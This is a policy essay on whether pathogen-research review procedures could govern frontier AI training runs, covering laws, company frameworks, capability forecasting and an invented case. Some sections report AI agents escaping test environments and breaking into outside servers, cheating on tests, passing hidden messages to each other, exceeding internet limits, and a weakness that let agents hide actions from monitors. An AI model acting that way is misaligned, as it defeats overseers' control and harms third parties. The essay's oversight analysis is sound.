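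These figures show that officials are willing to refuse experiments, but not that the refused experiments would have hurt anyone. Three former CDC officials interviewed for the paper all thought registration worked well. Two had been inspectors for the program, which may have inclined them to favor it. The third, who had moved to a laboratory that the program inspects, said that one of her scientists faced a year's wait to register.

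The authors thought the program's main weakness was that its list leaves out pathogens that somebody might engineer. They preferred the Canadian system, which requires a license for work with human pathogens regardless of who funds it. Canada also requires research laboratories to plan for the risks of experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, and it applies stricter rules to a list of especially dangerous agents.

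Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggested licensing only the riskiest AI research and development, using a mixture of standard checks and case-by-case judgment. They doubted that the case-by-case judgment would be reliable. In 2010 the National Research Council had found that it would be many decades before regulators could predict a pathogen's dangerous traits from its genome with enough certainty. An AI model's abilities might be just as hard to predict. If the evidence was too weak to show whether a risk was acceptable, Anderson-Samways and Acharya thought it might be right to slow or pause development until assessments improved.

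They also noted that the US government created the select agent rules in reaction to terrorism, and that equally strict AI rules might have to wait for a "warning shot".

### Approval for a training run

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge went further. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described a system that a government could build up in stages:

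1. A company tells the government about a planned frontier training run.
2. It also submits a risk assessment, with the abilities it expects the model to have, its security measures and its plans for testing. Independent assessors comment on it.
3. Eventually, the company needs a regulator's approval, and the run does not go ahead unless the regulator is satisfied that the risks are low enough.

Belfield compares the last stage to the approval that regulators require for "certain high-risk biological experiments or rocket launches". He mentions biological experiments only there in his account of preapproval, and he takes most of his models from nuclear energy.

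Belfield would use the amount of computing to decide which training runs a regulator examines, because people often discover what a model can do only after training it. The usual threshold at the time was 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, about five times his figure for GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023. Like a list of pathogens, a threshold makes clear in advance which projects the rule covers. But a company that finds a more efficient training method could produce an equally dangerous model below the threshold, and Belfield accepts that such improvements would make his plan much less compelling.

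He proposed controlling access to advanced computer chips to get around the funding problem. A frontier training run needs enormous numbers of these chips, and a few companies control most steps in making them. A government could refuse to let developers accumulate the chips unless they submitted to oversight, much as NIH can refuse to pay for an experiment.

Belfield was more optimistic than Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who thought AI was too cheap and widespread to control. The two papers are partly about different things. Small groups can copy or adapt an existing model for little money, but Belfield was writing about the largest new models, which he expected to cost billions of dollars and to come from five to 10 companies. Controlling chips could work for those training runs, but it would do little about a model that anyone can already download.

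*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what a company could disclose before a training run, including the expected dates, the amount of computing, a description of the data (and any biological sequences in it), and how the company will monitor the model as it develops. The company would also say how capable it expects the model to be and whether the model might approach a risk threshold. A reviewer could at least compare this forecast with the result.

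### When the law takes effect

Governments adopted some of these ideas, mostly the ones about notification. None of the measures in the table would have required a company to get official permission before starting training.

| Rule | Status | Before or during training | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Revoked in January 2025 | Report planned and current training above the threshold, with security measures | Report the results of safety tests |
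| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Before training, adopt a safety protocol, protect against theft and be able to shut the model down | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| AI Act (EU) | Duties for these models began in August 2025 | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold | Assess and reduce serious risks |
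| Code of practice under the AI Act | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Test at points set in advance, and continue only if the risks are acceptable | Complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | No duty tied to the start of a run | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
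| RAISE Act (New York) | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No duty tied to the start of a run | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report information about most models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so officials were already treating some models as a biological risk. Companies did not have to wait for a response before training. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

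SB 1047 would have required the most of developers before training. A developer would have needed safeguards in place before the run began, though it would have written its own safety protocol. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost even if nobody used them for anything risky. His objection makes sense for a model that is dangerous only in certain uses, but less so for one that can do damage during training.

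The EU's notification duty can apply before training ends or even starts, because developers have to plan their computing in advance. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission learns from the notice which models to watch, and the company can keep training in the meantime. The code of practice is stronger, because companies that sign it agree to stop developing a model if they themselves judge its risks unacceptable.

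SB 53 shifted California's focus back toward published policies and finished models, although it also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company applies both this law and the EU rules, covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might evade oversight. It largely excludes models still in training.

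### What companies had promised

The companies' own policies covered training in more detail than most of these laws did. In 2023 the UK government advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause development if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that three leading developers had set conditions for halting development and planned to test models during training as well as before release.

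A company can also withdraw such a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous ability. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must reduce the risks sufficiently before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also do so during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. But OpenAI must first notice that the model has reached Critical, and by then some of the training has already happened.

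### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The test used AI agents, models that can carry out a series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one. The agents broke out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that one of the models involved had not been released and that the agents were looking for answers to the test.

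The incident happened during an evaluation, but its causes began in training. OpenAI later found that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other, and that they had been leaving each other messages since May. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another warning the company had recently had about relying on tests. OpenAI had trained a model to work on long tasks and given a limited number of staff access to it. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not detected. The company paused access, used the failures to design new tests, and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

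On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale.

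This was close to what Shevlane and colleagues had recommended three years earlier. OpenAI used smaller runs to learn what a larger one might produce and waited for the evidence before going ahead. It also decided for itself when the evidence was good enough. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it restarted the large run on 28 August, 10 days after announcing the hold.

Anthropic, too, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported in July.

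The expense of these pauses suggests that the companies took the problem seriously. OpenAI said that its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to research, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Under the new rules, the monitoring system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert pointed to a serious violation and staff couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

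### The September training incident

A training run soon tested this arrangement. On 20 September an OpenAI research model got around the limits on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

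OpenAI therefore noticed the problem quickly but still exceeded its own limit by about two hours. The delay doesn't seem to have caused serious harm, but a more capable model might have done a great deal in that time. A developer that plans to rely on stopping dangerous runs needs to know that it can stop them.

OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. At about the same time, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI had already trained the model, so shelving it protected potential users but came too late to prevent any danger during training.

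OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It cut off its training environments from the internet and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The agents found several, including some that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing, though routes that are harder to exploit may still exist.

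The research organizations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier external pilot review had also found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

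### Safety cases for training

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a more regular procedure. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would amount to a safety case, an organized argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose.

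Engineers have long written safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. In AI, safety cases have usually been about release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines one as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied them to development, including training, and Belfield had suggested that regulators might ask for one before a training run. By September 2026 a leading developer was proposing something similar.

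The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the guidelines ask for:

- **Training.** Developers should check their training data and avoid rewarding a model for cheating. They should also track whether it recognizes that it is being tested, and set limits in advance that would block the run.
- **Containment.** They should repeatedly try to break the environment that isolates the model, using versions of the model from the run itself once they have assessed the risk of doing so.
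- **Monitoring.** They should watch the model's actions live, keep records that nobody can alter, and have a system that alerts staff and pauses the run automatically.

OpenAI made the last recommendation eight days after its own automatic shutdown failed. The other recommendations also respond to recent problems. A reviewer could check many of the recommendations without predicting exactly what the model will be able to do. For instance, a reviewer can test whether a shutdown system works before anyone knows what might trigger it.

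The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to pretraining or the use of models inside or outside the company. The word "continuing" means that a developer could begin a run and write the safety case once it had some results. A reviewer would then have better evidence than a forecast, but the model would already have been trained for a while.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each more capable model brings new and complicated behavior. Seven weeks later, while GPT-6.1 Astra was still on hold, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced them. A model now has to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI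 Foundation's board oversees them.

These reviewers can be separate from the team that trained the model, but they belong to the same organization. US agencies have so far asked for little more. On 16 October three of them published voluntary advice on incidents during training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise companies to start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, to work with independent auditors, and to make sure that monitoring and shutdown systems work before restarting an agent. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's current official term for AI.)

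### The argument over slowing down

Some AI company leaders wanted outsiders to have a larger role. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI summarized his three steps as placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment.

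Others rejected a general slowdown. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His example shows that a company can hold back voluntarily, but not that every company will, particularly when a rival is about to release something better. Trump opposed new limits more broadly and vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a nonbinding White House accord on internal controls and outside audits.

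OpenAI named its first evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.
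- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how models behave after later stages of training.

The evaluators will see much more than outside testers normally do. Depending on the task, OpenAI will give them training data, source code, unfinished models, and access to the staff responsible. This addresses a longstanding problem in pathogen oversight, where reviewers knew only what a research team chose to tell them. But the agreements cover assessment and reporting, and OpenAI still decides whether to continue a run.

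The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Altman had agreed to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, but these agreements give each group the access OpenAI considers necessary for its task. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

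Some former insiders doubt that better procedures will be enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on its major models, resigned in October and said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that people should look beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture. Mowshowitz agrees that determined people can get around any rule, but he also wants better laws.

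In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

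## Whether the pathogen procedure would work for a training run

None of the laws described so far requires a company to get permission before training a model, so there is no real case to study. A hypothetical case can still show which parts of the 2024 pathogen procedure would apply to a training run.

### An invented run under the 2024 policy

Larch is a fictional company, and all the figures about it are made up. It wants to make its pretrained model better at programming. It plans 60 days of reinforcement learning on software tasks, using four times as much computing as its previous run. The model from the previous run could complete 30% of a set of exercises in breaking into computers on a closed practice network.

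A frontier run has no obvious principal investigator to make the first judgment, because different teams prepare the tasks, operate the chips and test the results. Larch would have to make one person responsible, as the select agent regulations require laboratories to do. Otherwise each team could assume that another had checked.

The PI then compares the project with a list of dangerous outcomes. Biologists have had such lists since the Fink report, but AI has no settled equivalent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) says that even for biological risks alone, developers and policymakers have no clear and consistent view of which abilities are the most dangerous. The table shows four outcomes a regulator might list, with invented expert estimates of how likely Larch's run is to produce each.

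| Outcome | Experts' estimates | Reasonably anticipated? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can break into well-defended computers with little human help | 60% to 80% | Yes |
| The model can give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon | 1% to 15% | Disputed |
| The model acts outside the limits its operators have set | 20% to 40% | Yes |
| The model can carry out AI research with little human help | 30% to 50% | Yes |

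Finding flaws is part of programming, so experts would expect a model that is better at programming to be better at breaking into computers, even though Larch isn't trying to build a hacking tool. After the incidents of 2026, they would also think it fairly likely that the model would exceed its limits. Biology is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much training a model on software will improve its biology. The PI doesn't have to settle that, since one anticipated outcome is enough to require a review.

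Larch's version of the IRE would have to exclude anyone with a stake in the project. If Larch's employees own shares in the company, almost all of them have a stake, so Larch would have to recruit most of the committee from outside.

The committee has to consider whether a safer method would be equally effective. Larch could train for a shorter time, or leave out tasks that reward the model for finding security flaws, but the model would probably be worse at programming. A virologist can sometimes get the knowledge they want from a weakened virus or a computer model instead. Larch wants the trained model itself, so it could nearly always argue that no safer method is equally effective.

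The committee and the PI would then write a risk mitigation plan. It might contain these measures:

- Larch trains the model on computers with no route to the internet, and outside testers try to get past the barriers before the run starts.
- A monitoring system records everything the model does, and Larch demonstrates to the reviewers that it can stop the run within five minutes.
- Only 20 named employees can copy the weights, and they can do so only in pairs.
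- Larch pauses when it has used an eighth, a quarter and half of the planned computing, and tests a saved copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint.

The plan would also include stopping rules. Larch would have to halt, and tell the regulator within 24 hours, if any of the following happened:

- A checkpoint completes more than 60% of the break-in exercises.
- A checkpoint scores above the range that Larch forecast for any of the listed abilities.
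- The model reaches a computer outside its training environment.
- The monitoring or shutdown system fails.

NIH's tenfold growth limit for EcoHealth's viruses served a similar purpose, although it required immediate notice without setting a deadline in hours. The forecast rule is useful even if nobody knows how dangerous a particular score is. A score above the forecast range means the reviewers approved the run on a mistaken expectation and should look at it again.

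The deadlines would have to change. The 2024 policy allows 90 days for submitting a plan and another 90 for reviewing it, which together are three times the length of Larch's run. Its six-monthly progress report would arrive after the run had finished. A regulator could shorten these periods to weeks, or approve a series of similar runs in advance.

### How well anyone can forecast a model's abilities

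The experts in the example may be guessing, which is what worried Anderson-Samways and Acharya about rules based on risk. Researchers have since tested how well they can predict a model's abilities, mostly on models much smaller than frontier models.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) says that scores on particular tasks are usually noisier than a model's average error or need more computing to fit accurately. It also cites a claim that nobody can reliably forecast progress on a task until some model does better than chance.

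*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small differences in setup also changed the pattern. Scores on one test of common sense followed a smooth curve in one project and an irregular path in another. The paper's data came from two existing projects, and Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better methods may make forecasts more dependable.

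Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple got better results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They fitted a simple curve to the smaller runs and used it to predict scores on 12 tests for runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing. The predictions were off by an average of two percentage points, and by nearly six on grade-school math. When fitting the curve, however, they left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were too erratic. This is sensible for forecasting ordinary test scores, but a safety reviewer most needs a warning about abilities that small models don't have at all.

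Forecasters can also wait until the run has started. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the records of earlier pretraining runs. It used data from the first 20% of a new run to predict the scores for the rest. Its forecasts were off by an average of two percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve, even though the researchers had given the curve the model's true average error in advance. The network also gave a range for each forecast. These ranges were meant to contain the true score 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time. Larch would need ranges like these for its stopping rule.

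Larch's run is reinforcement learning, for which there is less evidence. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how scores rise with computing. They described the rise with an S-shaped curve:

*score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)<sup>B</sup>)*

Here C is the computing used so far, M is the amount at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run, then extended the run to 100,000. The later scores closely matched the forecast. However, the researchers measured success on math problems from the same collection as the training problems. They also found that some training methods that looked better in small runs did worse in large ones.

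Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on other kinds of problem. They trained one model on math problems and a copy on math with some coding, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Forecasts of math scores were accurate, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

They also compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which each doubling of computing adds the same number of points. The two curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the simpler curve was closer to the results for one run, but it predicted too much progress for the other, which was leveling off.

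In a hypothetical example, a model's score starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches 40% after 50,000 hours. If B is 1, the score at 25,000 hours was 33%, so the latest doubling added about seven points. Both curves then predict 47% at 100,000 hours. At 800,000 hours, the S-shaped curve predicts 58% and the simpler one 67%, and a reviewer can't tell from the early scores which to believe.

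| Study | Kind of training | How far ahead it predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Pretraining | Up to 6.7 times the computing | Average error of two points on 12 tests |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | From the first 20% of a run to the rest | Average error of two points on 66 tasks |
| Khatri and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Twice the computing | Close match on similar math problems |
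| Cheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Nearly twice the computing | Good for math, less reliable for coding and planning |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes another method that uses small models to predict whether an ability will appear in models with up to four times as much computing. None of this evidence would justify a confident forecast of everything a frontier run will produce, but it offers more support for approving the run in stages. With Larch's pauses at an eighth, a quarter and half of the planned computing, reviewers would need to look only one doubling ahead each time.

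Side effects are the hardest part to forecast. Cheng and colleagues trained models from two families on the same math problems, and the models' scores on many unrelated tasks moved in opposite directions. The disagreement about biology among Larch's experts is therefore reasonable, and asking more experts might not resolve it.

A forecast also depends on the tools testers give the model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, estimated how well the best AI agents would do on tests of programming and hacking. When they tried their method on 38 older models, its typical error for the best of them was about 10 percentage points. The choice of tools made a larger difference. With simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while the best public system using the same model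 solved 62%. Their forecasts for January 2026 were 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best ones. A stopping rule based on a test score has to specify the tools, or a developer could stay below the limit by testing with weaker ones.

Expertise may not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, subject experts did about as well overall as superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The subjects included AI benchmarks and others such as bioweapons and renewable energy, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* In a 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of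 AI Research*, the institute warned that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating AI progress. If so, a test based on what experts anticipate would tend to let too many training runs through.

Still, the 2024 test requires only a judgment that an outcome has a non-trivial likelihood. Larch's reviewers can decide that the run needs safeguards without knowing whether the model will complete 55% or 75% of the break-in exercises. Virologists judge proposals without anything like these curves. Poor forecasting causes more trouble when reviewers want to exempt a run, because they would have to be confident that a dangerous ability won't appear.

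### When every run meets the test

The definition of a PEPP excludes nearly all biological research, but developers train frontier models to give them new and stronger abilities, many of which are dangerous if misused. Larch's run meets the test, and so would its next run and its competitors' runs. A rule meant for unusual experiments would become a licensing requirement for every frontier developer.

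This could work if, as Belfield expected, only five to 10 companies train the largest models, because a regulator could examine that many. It would be unworkable with thousands of frontier runs. The regulator's staff would spend little time deciding whether a run needed review and most of their time deciding on the conditions. That is a licensing system, and its supporters should probably call it one, because a licence needs a law behind it and a way to appeal.

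The regulator could still treat runs differently according to how much risk they add. A reviewer could compare Larch's planned model with models that people can already use, much as Gryphon compared enhanced viruses with wild ones. If anyone can download an equally capable model, strict controls on Larch would achieve little. The weakness of this approach is that small increases compound. If each run adds 20% to the risk of the model before it, 10 runs multiply the risk by about six, even though no single run looks alarming.

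The 2026 policy would work much less well for training runs than the 2024 one. If a similar ban legally bound private companies and covered any run with a substantial risk of a listed outcome, it would stop Larch's run and probably every other frontier run. Some people want to halt frontier AI, but a review procedure would add little to a halt.

A regulator also needs a simple way to identify frontier runs, and the usual one is a threshold on the amount of computing used in training. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses the danger of relying on such proxies. In 1992, for example, Congress wrote detailed rules for digital music recorders, but its definition left out music stored on computer hard drives. When MP3 players arrived, a court found that the law didn't cover them. Simple rules, such as speed limits, can be useful despite their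 errors, but somebody has to update them.

Computing thresholds may already have this problem. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most AI rules assume models improve mainly through larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods, such as training models to reason at length. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much computing as its pretraining. The stage that taught the model to reason would therefore have added little to the total used for a computing threshold.

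Larch's run could be missed in the same way, because it starts from a model that already exists. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggested keeping a database of warning signs, such as an unusually large model, new kinds of training data or a different kind of later training. A run with several of these signs would need stricter precautions. This would catch some runs that a threshold misses, but regulators would learn which signs matter only after some models had proved dangerous.

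### Testing while the run is under way

A training run is easier to check partway through than a virus experiment. Engineers save copies of the model during training, so they can pause the run, test a copy, and then continue or go back to an earlier version. A stopping rule can therefore take effect before the model is as capable as its developer planned. In a virus experiment, researchers may see no clear sign of danger until they have already made the dangerous virus.

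A checkpoint test can still miss a sudden change. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, abilities generally appear at similar stages in different training runs, but some runs differ substantially. The last pause in Larch's plan comes at the halfway point, so the model would train for another 30 days without a required test. Larch could keep the three pauses for deciding whether to continue, and also run automated tests every few days.

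A model's measured ability also depends on how many attempts it gets. Cheng and colleagues gave one model a difficult set of puzzles before and after reinforcement learning on math. Its success rate on a single try rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. With 1,024 tries at each puzzle, it solved 34% before training and 51% afterward. An attacker who can keep trying until something works would care more about the results with 1,024 tries. On other tests, training improved the single-try score but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 1,024 tries. Larch's reviewers would have to set the number of tries for each exercise, and allow many more where an attacker could fail without consequence.

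### Authority over a private company

Larch's money comes from investors and customers, so it has no federal grants to lose. But Congress could regulate training runs by law, as it did with select agents, or the government could control access to chips, as Belfield proposed.

Control over chips could weaken with time. Caputo expected that if progress came from other methods, more companies would reach the frontier and regulators would have more trouble tracking them. That may still happen, but reinforcement learning now also requires a lot of computing. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased the computing for it more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. A regulator that could see who was using the chips would probably still notice a run like Larch's.

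Independence is a harder problem. Critics objected that NIH reviewed work it wanted to fund, but NIH was at least separate from the university. Larch pays for the run, carries it out, decides whether it is safe and profits from the result. Outside evaluators can reduce the company's control over the facts, as OpenAI's agreements with four of them may do. But they can't prevent a bad decision unless they, or the regulator they report to, have the power to stop a run.

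The regulator would need people who understand the work. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found the select agent program encouraging here because its federal inspectors mostly had enough expertise, although they needed more continuous training. They thought AI experts might be harder to recruit because private companies pay so much more. A regulator could hire outside specialists for particular reviews, but many of the best qualified will have worked for Larch or a competitor, or will hope to work for one.

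### Escaped viruses, stolen weights and runaway agents

A stored model is easier to contain than a stored virus in one respect. A virus can infect a laboratory worker, who may then carry it home by accident and spread it, whereas model weights do nothing until somebody runs them on suitable computers.

Theft is a worse problem for weights than for pathogens, because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice, and the thief can then make as many more copies as they like. The 2024 policy has one category for dangerous organisms and another for dangerous knowledge, but a set of weights combines the two. Someone who steals Larch's weights has the finished product and needs only the hardware to run it, whereas a reader of a worrying virology paper still needs a laboratory and practical skill, which Chan and colleagues consider substantial barriers.

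An agent that gets out of its training environment may do damage within minutes, faster than any virus. But Larch can switch it off while it is still running on Larch's chips, which nobody can do to an escaped virus. Larch would lose this advantage if its shutdown system failed, as OpenAI's did in September 2026, or if the agent copied its weights to another computer.

Reviewers can assess much of this before the run starts, with only a rough idea of how capable the model will become. They can hire people to attack the barriers, watch the company stop a test run, and check who can copy the weights. A stronger model might find a way out that the testers missed, so reviewers need to repeat the checks during the run. Biosafety committees face the same problem when an altered virus needs stricter containment than the original.

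### Safety research that needs a dangerous model

A review system could obstruct the research it depends on. Researchers need a deceptive model to check whether a test can detect one, and they have to try to defeat a safeguard to find out whether it works. Such work is a kind of gain-of-function research, because the researchers deliberately give a model a bad trait or an ability that its developers withheld.

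Chan and colleagues give the example of Evo 2, a model that analyzes and generates DNA sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect people from its training data. Another team trained the model further on such viruses, after which it had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. The study showed that excluding data isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself, which regulators and developers need to know. But as with the ferret studies, the result was also informative to anyone with bad intentions, in this case by showing that the safeguard could be undone.

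Anderson-Samways and Acharya made the comparison with biodefense directly. They suggested investing heavily in AI safety research if dangerous abilities proved hard to predict, but noted that such research might make models more capable. They also thought developers and evaluators should probably keep some tests of dangerous abilities private, because someone could train a model to do well on them.

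AI safety researchers could reasonably ask for an exemption. The 2014 funding pause stopped work on mice that could help scientists test MERS treatments, and a blanket rule against dangerous models could stop comparable work on AI. But a model built for safety research could still do harm if somebody stole it. The 2024 policy's approach to vaccine work would be better than an exemption, because it usually spared such work the strictest review but still required scientists to consider what they might produce.

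For AI, that would let most of this research proceed without delay, because scientists can often use a small model, and a deceptive model that can barely write a program poses little threat. But results from a weak model may not apply to a strong one, just as a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. Researchers who need a frontier model should therefore go through the full review and keep the weights secure. Reviewers could also borrow what Epstein called the "No Blue Sky" principle and ask whether ordinary training could plausibly produce the trait being studied. If it couldn't, creating the trait would add danger and teach little about real models.

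### Before the run, after it, or both

The argument for reviewing runs is strongest for dangers that arise before release, such as theft or a break-in during a test. Changes are also easiest to make at the planning stage. Once Larch has paid for 60 days of training, it will be reluctant to throw the result away, and its staff will know how to produce it again.

One argument for reviewing finished models is that testers can examine the model itself and don't have to delay a useful product because of a forecast that may be wrong. Much of the risk from misuse also depends on what a company decides after training, including who gets access and which requests the model refuses.

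Experts can't easily tell how much even a finished model would help an attacker. Chan and colleagues cite a randomized study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to virology. But in a 2026 study of biological tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts should therefore be modest about predicting what a model that nobody has trained would do. This uncertainty is a strong argument against refusing a run *solely* because of a forecast about misuse, but a weaker one against requiring Larch to secure its weights and prove that it can stop the run.

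Holding one review before the training run and another before release would let reviewers consider each issue when they have the evidence for it. In the first, they would mainly check containment, monitoring and the stopping rules. In the second, they would examine the model's abilities and the safeguards for users. The checkpoint results would help with the second review, so the company wouldn't have to start again. The objection is that two reviews would be expensive for the company and would strain a regulator with few qualified staff. There is also a risk that each set of reviewers would leave a difficult problem to the other.

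A regulator that could conduct only one review would have to time it according to what Larch planned to do with the model. If Larch intended to publish the weights, the last chance to prevent misuse would be just before release, because nobody could recall the copies afterward. If Larch planned to use the model internally for months first, a review just before release would leave the model running all that time without an outside check.
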